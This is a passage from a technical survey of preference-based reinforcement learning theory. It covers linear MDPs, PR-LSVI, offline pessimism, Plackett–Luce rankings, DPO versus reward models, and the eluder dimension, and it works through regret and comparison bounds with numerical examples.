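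To remove S from the number of trajectories too, the transitions need structure of their own. The usual assumption is a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP, in which the same features describe both rewards and transitions:

r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ and P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩,

where θ and μ are unknown. For example, the d features might be proportions that add up to 1. Each state–action pair is then a mixture of d basic situations, and each situation has its own distribution over next states. Under this assumption, the expected value of the next state is linear in φ(s, a) for any way of assigning values to states. The learner can therefore plan backwards with d numbers per step, however many states there are.

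For linear MDPs, Zhan and colleagues give a version of REGIME that estimates each policy's average features directly, without a transition model. It needs about (d⁶ + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories if the policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. It still needs κ²d²/ε² comparisons. Both counts leave out the same factors as before. REGIME chooses its pairs by the same maximisation as LPbRL, so neither version of REGIME runs in polynomial time.

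### Random noise in place of bonuses

Wu and Sun solved the computational problem for linear MDPs by replacing the search for the most uncertain policies with random noise. In each round the learner draws a weight vector from a Gaussian distribution centered on its estimate and plans as if those weights were correct. The spread of the distribution matches the shape of the confidence ellipsoid. In the robot arm example, the spread is five times as large along smoothness as along speed. In some rounds the learner therefore overrates smooth movements, tries them and finds out how the judge ranks them.

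This is much easier to compute than a bonus. The drawn weights assign an ordinary reward to every state and action, so the learner can plan backwards as usual. The algorithm is called PR-LSVI, for preference-based and randomised least-squares value iteration. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits the reward weights to the verdicts by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise.
2. It works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the value of the next state as a linear function of the features, by least squares, and adds noise again. Where it has too little data for a reliable fit, it replaces the fitted value with the largest possible one.
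3. It runs the policy that is best for these noisy values, and it also runs the policy from the previous round.
4. It asks for a comparison of the two trajectories only if sampled reward functions disagree enough about the difference between them.

The noise makes only some rounds optimistic, which is enough for the proof as long as each round has at least some fixed chance that the noisy values are at least as favourable as the true ones. In the related proof by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, this chance is at least 8.5%. Using noise multiplies the regret by an additional factor, typically √d, because a Gaussian vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so the random weights can land √d times as far from the estimate as the edge of the ellipsoid. Efroni and colleagues found the same factor in their tabular setting with known transitions, with SA in place of d. With K episodes and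 rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their optimistic algorithm has regret of order SAH√K, while the version with random draws has regret of order (SA)^(3/2)·H√K and runs in polynomial time.

The algorithm compares each new policy with the previous one because the proof of optimism requires a comparison policy that doesn't depend on the current round's noise. This choice also makes the regret easy to count, because each policy runs twice, once as the new policy and once as the old one. Wu and Sun give a practical reason not to draw both trajectories from the same policy. As a policy becomes less random, its trajectories become more alike, and comparing two of them gives little information.

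The learner draws pairs of weight vectors θ₀ and θ₁ from the noisy distribution and requests a comparison if the average absolute value of ⟨x, θ₀ − θ₁⟩ exceeds a threshold ε, where x is again the difference in features between the two trajectories. (In this subsection and the next two, ε is this threshold, not the error of the final policy.) For Gaussian noise of scale σ, the average equals (2σ/√π)·‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, so the rule is a threshold on the uncertainty ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. In the robot arm example with σ = 1, the average is about 0.11 for a pair that differs by 1 in speed and 0.56 for a pair that differs by 1 in smoothness. With a threshold of 0.2, the learner would ask about the second pair and skip the first.

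The main theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so returns lie between 0 and H. The feature vector of a trajectory has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most B. With γ = √(κ + B²), and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after T rounds is at most

εT√d + d³H^(5/2)·γ√T + d^(17/2)·H^(11/2)·γ³,

and the number of comparisons is at most d⁴γ⁴/ε². The first term is the cost of the comparisons the learner skips. For the Bradley–Terry model with finitely many actions, the running time is polynomial in d, H and A. This was the first algorithm for preferences to combine sublinear worst-case regret with polynomial running time, even for tabular problems. Wu and Sun also designed a nonlinear counterpart called PbTS.

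### What the bound means in numbers

For a small problem with d = 10, H = 5 and B = 5, κ is about 150 and γ is about 13. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the coefficient of √T is about 740,000, and the term that doesn't depend on T is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

The regret in this theorem adds up the shortfalls of both policies. Each policy can fall short by at most H = 5 per round, so regret after T rounds is at most 10T, and a bound above that gives no information. The √T term falls below 10T after about 5.5 billion rounds, or 11 billion episodes, since each round has two. The term without T falls below 10T only after about 5 × 10¹⁴ rounds, or 10¹⁵ episodes, and until then the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that never improves.

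The term without T remains the largest until about 5 × 10¹⁹ rounds, although authors usually treat such a term as negligible because it doesn't grow. Most of its size comes from the factor d^(17/2), which is about 300 million for d = 10. The robot on the grid has one feature per state–action pair, so d = 400 and this factor alone is about 10²².

The bound on comparisons is similarly large. With a threshold of ε = 0.01, skipped comparisons add only about 0.03 per round to the regret bound, but the learner may ask for up to 3 × 10¹² comparisons. Wu and Sun mention that InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, had only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback in its training data.

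The polynomial bound rules out exponential growth with the number of features, and its √T term gives the right rate for long runs. It does not rule out exponential growth with the horizon, because κ is part of the bound and contains e^H when returns can reach H. The bound also does not predict how much data the algorithm would use on a given problem, because the proof allows for the worst case at every step. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H may be loose, so the exponent of d may reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

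### Fewer comparisons or less regret

The threshold ε lets the learner trade comparisons for regret. If ε = T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, the regret of PR-LSVI grows as T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons as T^(2β). For T = 1 million, leaving out everything except the powers of T:

| β | Regret | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

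No algorithm can improve on these powers of T in the worst case. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved that any algorithm whose regret is at most of order T^(1−β) needs at least order T^(2β) comparisons on some problem. Their proof is for contextual dueling bandits, the case H = 1, so the bound also applies to longer episodes.

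If two actions differ in reward by Δ = T^(−β), the learner needs about 1/Δ² = T^(2β) comparisons to tell which is better, as in the tabular duels. With far fewer, it risks choosing the worse action in every round and losing a total reward of ΔT = T^(1−β).

The number of comparisons needed for a given average shortfall per round does not depend on the length of the run. An average shortfall of T^(−β) requires T^(2β) comparisons, so a shortfall of 0.01 requires about 10,000, whether the learner runs for a million rounds or a billion. This is the same 1/ε² rate as in the bounds for finding an ε-optimal policy.

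The lower bound relies on problems in which the best two actions are almost equally good. Sekhari and colleagues also give an algorithm for contextual dueling bandits that needs far fewer comparisons when the best action is clearly better. It requests a comparison only when the preference functions still consistent with the data imply different best actions. If the best action beats every other by at least a fixed gap Δ in every context, the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/Δ² and grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm doesn't need Δ as an input. PR-LSVI's bound on comparisons is the same for easy and hard problems.

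### Smaller exponents since 2025

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues made the largest improvement so far. They keep the linear reward, the random weights and the comparison with the previous policy, but instead of linear transitions they assume a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that works reliably in the environment can serve as the subroutine.

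The regret of their algorithm, averaged over the two policies, is of order √(κd³T). The corresponding term for PR-LSVI grows as d³√(κT) when κ is large, so the exponent of d falls from 3 to 3/2. The terms that don't depend on T grow only as d√κ. For d = 10 and κ = 150, the coefficient of √T is about 390, and the bound falls below the trivial bound of 5 per round after about 6,000 rounds. These figures ignore constants, logarithms and the bounds on the lengths of the vectors.

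Much of the gain arises because the 6,000 rounds don't include the episodes that the subroutine uses to find a policy for each random reward, whereas the bound for PR-LSVI accounts for learning the transitions. The result is therefore mainly a bound on comparisons, and the number of episodes depends on the subroutine.

A second version of the algorithm needs about κd³/ε² comparisons to find an ε-optimal policy, with the same omissions. REGIME needs κ²d²/ε², so the newer algorithm needs fewer when κ is larger than d. For d = 10, it needs 15 times fewer when κ = 150, but about twice as many when returns are between 0 and 1 and κ is about 5. It also avoids REGIME's intractable search over pairs of policies.

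This version draws its random weights around zero instead of around the current estimate. It therefore chooses trajectories by optimising pure noise, which is strongest in the directions with the least data. As in REGIME, the choice doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts, so people could in principle label all the trajectories at the end. Regret during exploration can be high for the same reason.

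Another variant, designed for low regret, collects trajectories in batches and requests labels only when the new pairs have increased the determinant of the information matrix by a fixed factor. This limits the number of batches to order d log T, and people can label each batch in parallel. Within each batch, the algorithm picks the most informative pairs one by one until they provide as much information as labelling every pair once. The regret bound rises only by a constant factor, but in the worst case the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to T, as the lower bound requires for regret of order √T.

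Other recent work extends such bounds to more kinds of feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same sample-complexity guarantee for learning from comparisons as for learning from a reward for the whole trajectory. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a bound for general function classes that gives a rate for linear function approximation as a special case.

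Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also tested their algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. All versions performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and the version that selects informative pairs needed the fewest comparisons. None used more than 150 comparisons, while the ordinary learner observed the true reward about 4.9 million times. The algorithms trained on simulated experience for every new reward estimate, so they needed less feedback but not fewer episodes. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward, so the experiment doesn't test how well the algorithms work with human judges whose preferences don't fit a linear reward.

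## Linear rewards learned from a fixed dataset

Unlike an online learner, a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect more comparisons that differ in a poorly estimated feature, so its guarantee depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues worked out this dependence for rewards that are linear in d known features. In their main setting, the contextual bandit, the dataset holds n comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt, and the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. Feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, so rewards lie between −LB and LB.

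### Accurate only where the data are

As in the online setting, comparison i measures the weights only along the difference in features, xᵢ = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀). The data covariance is the average

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n,

which equals the information matrix V of the online algorithms divided by n. Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. When Σ is invertible, with probability at least 1 − δ,

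‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

Here C is a constant and 1/γ is the link constant κ.

In the proof, the log-likelihood has curvature at least γ along the compared directions, so weights far from the truth fit the data noticeably worse. Noise in the comparison outcomes gives the log-likelihood a gradient of about √(d/n) at the true weights, and dividing this gradient by γ gives the bound.

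The square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the estimated reward difference over the pairs in the dataset. A small value therefore guarantees good predictions only for pairs like those. For the robot arm, with 100 comparisons that differ in speed and four that differ in smoothness, a value of 0.1 allows an error of about 0.1 in the weight for speed but 0.5 in the weight for smoothness. With no comparisons that differ in smoothness, the data would not restrict that weight at all.

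No algorithm can overcome such a gap in the data. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) consider two actions whose feature difference is not a linear combination of the feature differences in the dataset. They prove that the same comparisons are then just as uninformative under some second reward function, and that every algorithm's expected loss stays positive on at least one of the two problems, however large n becomes.

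### A greedy policy that never improves

Zhu and colleagues show that the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, can fail even when the estimate converges in the norm above. Their example has one state, four actions and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9), with B = 2.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after one unlucky verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
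| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The other is between a₂ and a₃, which differ only in the first. The learner therefore estimates the second weight accurately, but its estimate of the first weight depends on a single comparison.

The reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, so a₂ wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, maximum likelihood sets the first weight to roughly 1.4 instead of −1, which is about as large as the limit on the weights' length allows. The greedy policy then picks a₁, whose reward is 1 lower than that of a₄. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ don't correct the mistake, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 for large n. The theorem's lower bound is weaker, an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every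 n > 1.

Zhu and colleagues link this failure to overoptimisation, where the true reward first rises and then falls as developers train a policy against a learned reward model. The example is extreme, however, because the crucial pair appears only once no matter how large the dataset is. If the pairs come from a fixed distribution, each pair with positive probability tends to appear more often as the dataset grows. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that when the compared responses come from the reference policy, and under conditions on the model class, the greedy policy's expected regret falls exponentially with n. The constants depend on the class, so the theorem doesn't guarantee small regret at any particular n.

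### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues avoid this failure by adding pessimism to maximum likelihood:

1. The learner fits θ̂ to the comparisons.
2. It forms the confidence ellipsoid of all weights whose distance from θ̂ is at most f, where f is the right-hand side of the estimation bound.
3. For each policy π, it computes the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid give.
4. It returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

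The third step has a closed form. If φ(π) is the average feature vector of the responses that π chooses, the pessimistic value is

⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − f·‖φ(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹},

where v is a fixed reference vector. The first part is the estimated value relative to v, and the second is a penalty for features that the comparisons cover badly. If Σ has no inverse, the algorithm adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it, which adds λB² under the square root in f.

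In the four-action problem with v = 0, the pessimistic rewards of a₁ and a₂ can't exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1 as long as the true weights lie in the ellipsoid. Action a₃ has a reward of 0 under any weights. The learner therefore chooses a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1, and it chooses a₄ once it has estimated the second weight accurately enough. The theorem bounds its loss by a constant times log(1/δ)/√n. Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem 100 times for each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500. The greedy policy still performed poorly as the estimation error fell, but the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

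The same argument works in general. With high probability, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The returned policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its shortfall is at most the amount by which pessimism underrates the best policy π*. Ignoring constants, this gives

shortfall ≤ κΛ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n), where Λ = ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

Λ is the coverage term, the linear form of concentrability. It depends on how well the data cover the best policy, π*, and the guarantee is no weaker if the data don't cover bad policies at all. If the data cover π* poorly but cover another good policy well, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy.

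The reference vector v keeps Λ from including uncertainty that doesn't affect which action is better. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With v = 0, the coverage term for the action (1, 1) is about 1/√λ, which is 100 for λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the first weight can't affect which action is better, because both actions have the same first feature. Setting v = (1, 0) cancels that feature and reduces the coverage term to at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a reference policy for the same purpose, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

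For longer episodes, the same guarantee holds when people compare whole trajectories and the learner knows the transitions. As in the online bounds, κ can then grow exponentially with H. Pessimism is harder to apply when people instead compare single actions by the best return still attainable after each one, because these comparisons give a confidence bound only for the optimal value function, and pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of every policy. The paper leaves this case open.

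Zhu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on Λ, d and n can't be improved. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ², every algorithm has a shortfall of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. This lower bound doesn't contain κ. The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. At each prompt, the learner must find out which of a₁ and a₂ is slightly better, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve a₁. That leaves about n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons per prompt, too few to detect a gap much smaller than Λ√(d/n).

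Computing the pessimistic value exactly may be impractical for a neural network. Developers of language models usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis justifies such penalties, because the penalties keep the policy close to responses that the data cover. A KL penalty only loosely matches pessimism, however, because it measures how unusual a response is under the reference policy, not how uncertain its reward is.

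### Ranking several responses at once

InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses to each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to such rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of K items, choosing each with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then picks the best of those left in the same way until all are ranked. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks the first as best with probability 67%, then picks the second over the third with probability 73%, and so produces the correct ranking 49% of the time.

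A learner can fit the weights by maximizing the likelihood of the full rankings, or it can split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge and that both lead to a good policy when combined with pessimism. For n rankings, the bound for split pairs has the same form as the bound for n comparisons, with Σ averaged over all the pairs. The bound for full rankings is larger by a factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof.

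Zhu and colleagues prove that the full-ranking estimate has a smaller asymptotic variance than the estimate that splits rankings into pairs, so it is more accurate with enough data. Splitting treats pairs from the same ranking as independent, although they are not. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes this as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with three features, the full-ranking estimate also had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for K = 9 than for K = 4. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the early language models Starling 7B and 34B used the full-ranking method.

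Neither finite-sample bound improves as K grows, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many judgments are saved by asking for a ranking of nine responses instead of a single comparison, except through any gain in coverage. K can't grow far anyway. Zhu and colleagues cite advice that people should rank no more than seven options.

### Thirty-seven million comparisons

To see what the guarantee requires, take a reward model with d = 4,096 features, LB = 2, a target shortfall of ε = 0.1 and a coverage term of Λ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is

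n = κ²Λ²d/ε².

The estimation lemma uses γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), so κ is about 9.5 and n is about 37 million. However, rewards between −2 and 2 can differ by 4, so the lemma's proof uses 2LB instead of LB. This raises κ to about 57 and n to about 1.3 billion.

With the roughly 30,000 pieces of feedback used for InstructGPT, the bound on the shortfall is about 3.5 for the smaller κ and 21 for the larger, again ignoring constants and logarithms. No policy can fall short by more than 4 on this reward scale, so the bound gives almost no information for the smaller κ and none for the larger.

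Even a coverage term of 1 is optimistic. The average of ‖xᵢ‖² in the Σ⁻¹ norm over the dataset always equals d, so the feature difference of a typical compared pair has a coverage term of √4,096 = 64. The best policy's term can be much smaller only because φ(π*) is an average over prompts, so differences from v can cancel. Λ = 64 would require 4,096 times as many comparisons as Λ = 1.

### Is the bound loose, or are the assumptions wrong?

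The theorem gives a sufficient number of comparisons, so a model trained successfully on fewer doesn't contradict it. The link constant κ accounts for much of the excess. The proof uses the smallest possible slope for every comparison, but the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4 when two responses have similar rewards. With κ = 4, the bound for the example is about 6.6 million comparisons instead of 37 million or 1.3 billion. Removing κ, as in the lower bound, leaves about 410,000, still 14 times the figure for InstructGPT. The lower bound rules out a better dependence on d in the worst case, so any further reduction has to come from features or rewards easier than the worst case.

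Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d features matter, so the other weights are zero. The best possible squared estimation error, in the Σ norm, then falls from order d/n to order k·log(d/k)/n. An estimator that reaches this rate has to search through all sets of k features, which is impractical. Adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights gives nearly the same rate, k·log(d)/n, in reasonable time, provided that the compared features are not too strongly correlated. Without this condition, their bound for the penalised method weakens to order √(k·log(d)/n).

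If 5% of the 4,096 features mattered, the effective d would fall to about 610, and the number of comparisons needed would fall from 37 million to about 5.6 million. Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B model with 2,048 features, using between 800 and 3,200 comparisons. Accuracy on new comparisons improved by at least 3%. On one of the two datasets, the fitted model used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. This doesn't establish that human preferences depend on so few features, because the penalty pushes weights to zero and the number of features in use grew with the data.

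Another possibility is that the best response is clearly better than the others. Sekhari and colleagues used such gaps to save comparisons online. For fixed datasets, Chen and Tan give an algorithm, RL-LOW, whose guarantee improves with the gaps. To compare two actions, it writes their difference in features as a weighted sum of the differences in the dataset, choosing the weights that give the least variance. It then adds up the observed log-odds with the same weights. For finitely many states and actions, a unique best action in each state and a large enough n, the expected shortfall is at most

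exp(−n/(C·h)),

where the hardness h is the largest ratio of variance to squared gap among all suboptimal actions. With a variance factor of 1, a gap of 0.1 gives h = 100 and a gap of 0.01 gives h = 10,000. Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm can have a better dependence on h in the exponent.

The exponential rate improves greatly on 1/√n when gaps are wide, but it helps less with language models, where many responses to a prompt may be almost equally good. The constant C also depends on the range of the rewards. In the worst case, RL-LOW's expected shortfall is of order 1/√n. Converting the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues into an expectation gives √(log n/n), so RL-LOW improves on it by only a logarithmic factor in that case.

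Developers can also reduce the number of comparisons by carefully choosing which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests this in a simulation with linear rewards. Drawing pairs in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities, which favors the responses it produces most often, performed poorly. Drawing them uniformly was inefficient with small budgets. Choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty in the directions that affect the final policy led to better results.

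The bound assumes fixed features, but Zhu and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT could also train them. The bound therefore doesn't apply to InstructGPT, and neither tightening it nor collecting more comparisons would change that. Their extension to nonlinear rewards leaves an error that doesn't vanish as n grows. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network, the benefit of the sparsity penalty fell to 0.9%, so results for frozen features may not fully hold when the features are trained.

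Freezing the features allows the linear analysis to be applied, but it doesn't make the reward linear in those features. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not establish realizability. The bound in the worked example is therefore loose for many datasets and also rests on assumptions that real reward models usually violate, and we can't tell how much each problem contributes to the gap between 37 million and 30,000.

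### Learning a reward or training the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on a formula for the policy π that is best under a KL penalty of strength β. If μ is the reference policy, then

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response and c(x) depends only on the prompt. Since c(x) doesn't affect preferences, DPO puts the logarithm of the probability ratio in place of the reward and maximises the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another implies a reward difference of 0.14, or a win rate of 53%.

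*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with learning a reward first. The paper assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are linear in d_R features. It also assumes that policies are loglinear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features, and that each method finds the exact optimum of its training objective. The table omits constants, logarithms, coverage terms and κ.

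| Source of shortfall | Reward first | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| KL penalty | at most β times the divergence of the best policy from μ | same |
| Reward not linear, best fit off by ε_app | 2ε_app | the smaller of 2ε_app and a term of order β |

Suppose d_R = d_P = 4,096 and β = 0.1. For n = 30,000, the terms for limited data are 0.37 with a reward model and 1.37 with DPO. For n = 4 million, they are 0.03 and 0.01, so DPO has the smaller bound. The two terms are equal at n = d/β², or about 410,000. These figures omit the same things as the table.

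If developers can adjust β, they can set it close to zero when they learn the reward first, which avoids the error that the penalty adds. They can't do this with DPO, because its error from limited data grows as β shrinks. DPO does best with β of order √(d_P/n), which gives an error of the same order. The choice between the methods then depends mainly on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. Nika and colleagues argue that the policy often needs more in problems with several steps, and they extend both bounds to deterministic transitions.

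DPO's advantage at large n comes partly from the analysis. Its 1/n rate is possible because the KL penalty makes the objective curved, so a small error in the weights lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. A policy trained with the same penalty on a learned reward benefits from the same curvature, but the proof of the √(d_R/n) bound doesn't use it.

DPO's apparent robustness to a nonlinear reward also depends on the policy class containing the best policy under the penalty. If it doesn't, the advantage can disappear. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that the ranking of the two methods depends on the kind of misspecification, and supports this with experiments on small language models.

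## General function classes and the eluder dimension

The linear algorithms measure uncertainty with an information matrix, which records how much data the learner has in each feature direction. A neural network whose weights are all trained has no fixed features, so the learner needs another way to tell which comparisons would be informative. It can keep every function in its class that fits the data well and treat a comparison as uncertain if those functions disagree about it. A bound on the number of comparisons then depends on how often functions that agree on all past data can still disagree on new data. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced the eluder dimension to measure this.

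### Definition and two examples

An input x is α-independent of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

√((f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))²) ≤ α, but |f(x) − g(x)| > α.

The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some α′ ≥ α, every input is α′-independent of the ones before it.

Two functions can nearly agree on every input seen so far and still differ noticeably on the next one. The "eluder" is an imaginary opponent who chooses the inputs and tries to keep showing the learner something it can't yet predict. The eluder dimension is the largest number of inputs in a row for which the opponent can succeed.

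The linear class consists of the functions f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ and x have d coordinates and length at most 1. The opponent can show the d coordinate directions one after another, since two weight vectors can agree on the first few coordinates and differ on the next. But two weight vectors that nearly agree on all d coordinates also nearly agree on every other input. The opponent can make the sequence somewhat longer by starting with short vectors. With one feature and one weight, both between 0 and 1, a new input is independent only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs. That sum therefore at least doubles each time, so at α = 0.01 the sequence has at most 15 inputs. In general, the eluder dimension of the linear class is of order d·log(1/α), or about d ignoring the logarithm.

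Another example has N inputs and N functions, where function i equals 1 at input i and 0 everywhere else. The inputs could be N possible responses to a prompt, exactly one of which is good. After the opponent has shown inputs 1 to 10, functions 11 and 12 have both predicted 0 every time, yet they differ on input 11. The opponent can continue this way as long as at least two inputs have not been shown, so the eluder dimension is N − 1 at every scale below 1. (Russo and Van Roy give N, which is exact if the class also contains the function that is zero everywhere.) The logarithm of the number of functions is only log N, so for N = 1 million, the eluder dimension is about a million and the logarithm is about 14.

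Osband and Van Roy prove in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) that the eluder dimension never exceeds the number of inputs, so these indicator functions are close to the worst case. A table of rewards for S states and A actions therefore has an eluder dimension of at most SA.

### Why exploration needs this measure and prediction does not

In ordinary prediction, training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so a function that fits enough training data also predicts well on new data. For a finite class, the logarithm of its size bounds how much data is needed. With the indicator functions, a learner that always predicts 0 is wrong on only one of the N inputs, but this doesn't help it find the good response. Even without noise, it has to try about half of the million responses on average to find the right one.

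Whenever a learner that explores updates its estimate, it moves to policies that look good under the new estimate. These policies can lead to inputs on which the estimate may be wrong, even if it was accurate on earlier inputs. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

To see why, suppose the learner keeps all functions whose total squared distance from the best fit on past inputs is at most β. Any two of them then have a total squared disagreement of at most 4β on those inputs. Suppose they disagree by more than α on a new input. If that input is α-dependent on some group of past inputs, meaning not α-independent of them, the two functions must also have a squared disagreement of more than α² on that group. So there can be fewer than 4β/α² separate groups of this kind. But when the eluder dimension is D, no group can hold more than D inputs that are each independent of their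 predecessors, so in a long sequence some input must depend on many groups. Russo and Van Roy conclude that the disagreement on the chosen input exceeds α in at most

(4β/α² + 1)·D rounds.

The radius β grows with the size of the class, because a larger class contains more functions that fit the data by chance. For a finite class, β grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces the number of functions. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a given distance of one of them at every input. For the linear class, the logarithm of the covering number, L, is again about d.

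Adding up the disagreements over T rounds gives regret of order √(D·L·T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For the linear class, D and L are both about d, which gives the familiar d√T. For the indicator functions, the regret is √(N·log N·T).

The eluder dimension gives an upper bound on the data needed, but this bound can be too high. According to Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the eluder dimension is exponentially large even for a single neuron of a common type, although a different algorithm learns that class with less data.

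### Optimism with general classes

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bound for trajectory preferences with general function classes. Its algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), assumes that a function in a known class gives the probability of preferring one trajectory to another, and that the transitions belong to another known class. It doesn't assume a reward, so regret measures lost win probability instead. If π* is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, then playing π increases regret by the probability that π* beats π, minus 1/2.

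In each round, PbOP does the following:

1. It fits a preference function to the past verdicts by least squares, counting each verdict as 1 or 0. It keeps every function in the class whose total squared distance from this fit is at most β.
2. It fits the transitions in a similar way and keeps every transition model close to the fit.
3. It computes two bonuses. The preference bonus of a pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement about that pair among the preference functions it kept. The transition bonus of a trajectory adds up the largest disagreements among the transition models at each step.
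4. It keeps every policy that could still be unbeaten. Against each other policy, the estimated win probability plus the average bonuses must be at least 1/2.
5. From these policies it picks the two with the largest total bonus, runs both and asks for a comparison.

The last two steps are the same as in LPbRL, the linear algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, except that they use disagreement between functions instead of the width of an ellipsoid.

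The second step needs a new method because PbOP receives no rewards and so has no value estimate. Earlier algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning use their current value estimate to predict only the average value of the next state, since planning doesn't require its full distribution. At each state–action pair, PbOP instead considers all functions that assign each state a number between 0 and 1, picks the one whose average over next states differs most among the remaining models, and learns to predict that average.

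With D for eluder dimensions, L for logarithms of covering numbers, and subscripts P for transitions and T for preferences, the regret after K rounds is of order

√(D_P·L_P·H·K) + √(D_T·L_T·K).

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The number of states and actions doesn't appear, except through the complexity of the classes.

For one-step problems, only the second term remains, and about D_T·L_T/ε² comparisons reduce the average shortfall in win probability to ε. If one response out of a million is good and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.4 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and other logarithms. If the number of comparisons depended on the class size only through its logarithm, as in prediction, about 1,400 would suffice.

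Chen and colleagues also let the learner run n policies per round and have judges compare every pair. For a fixed number of episodes, the preference term then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the transition term doesn't change. Going from two policies to eight halves the preference term but takes seven times as many comparisons over the same number of episodes, so running more policies per round reduces the number of episodes needed but not the number of comparisons.

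Like LPbRL, PbOP has to search through all policies, including those that depend on the whole history of an episode. Chen and colleagues describe PbOP as computationally inefficient.

### The general bound in the linear case

If preference probabilities and transitions are both linear in known features, with d_T and d_P features, the regret becomes

d_P√(HK) + d_T√K.

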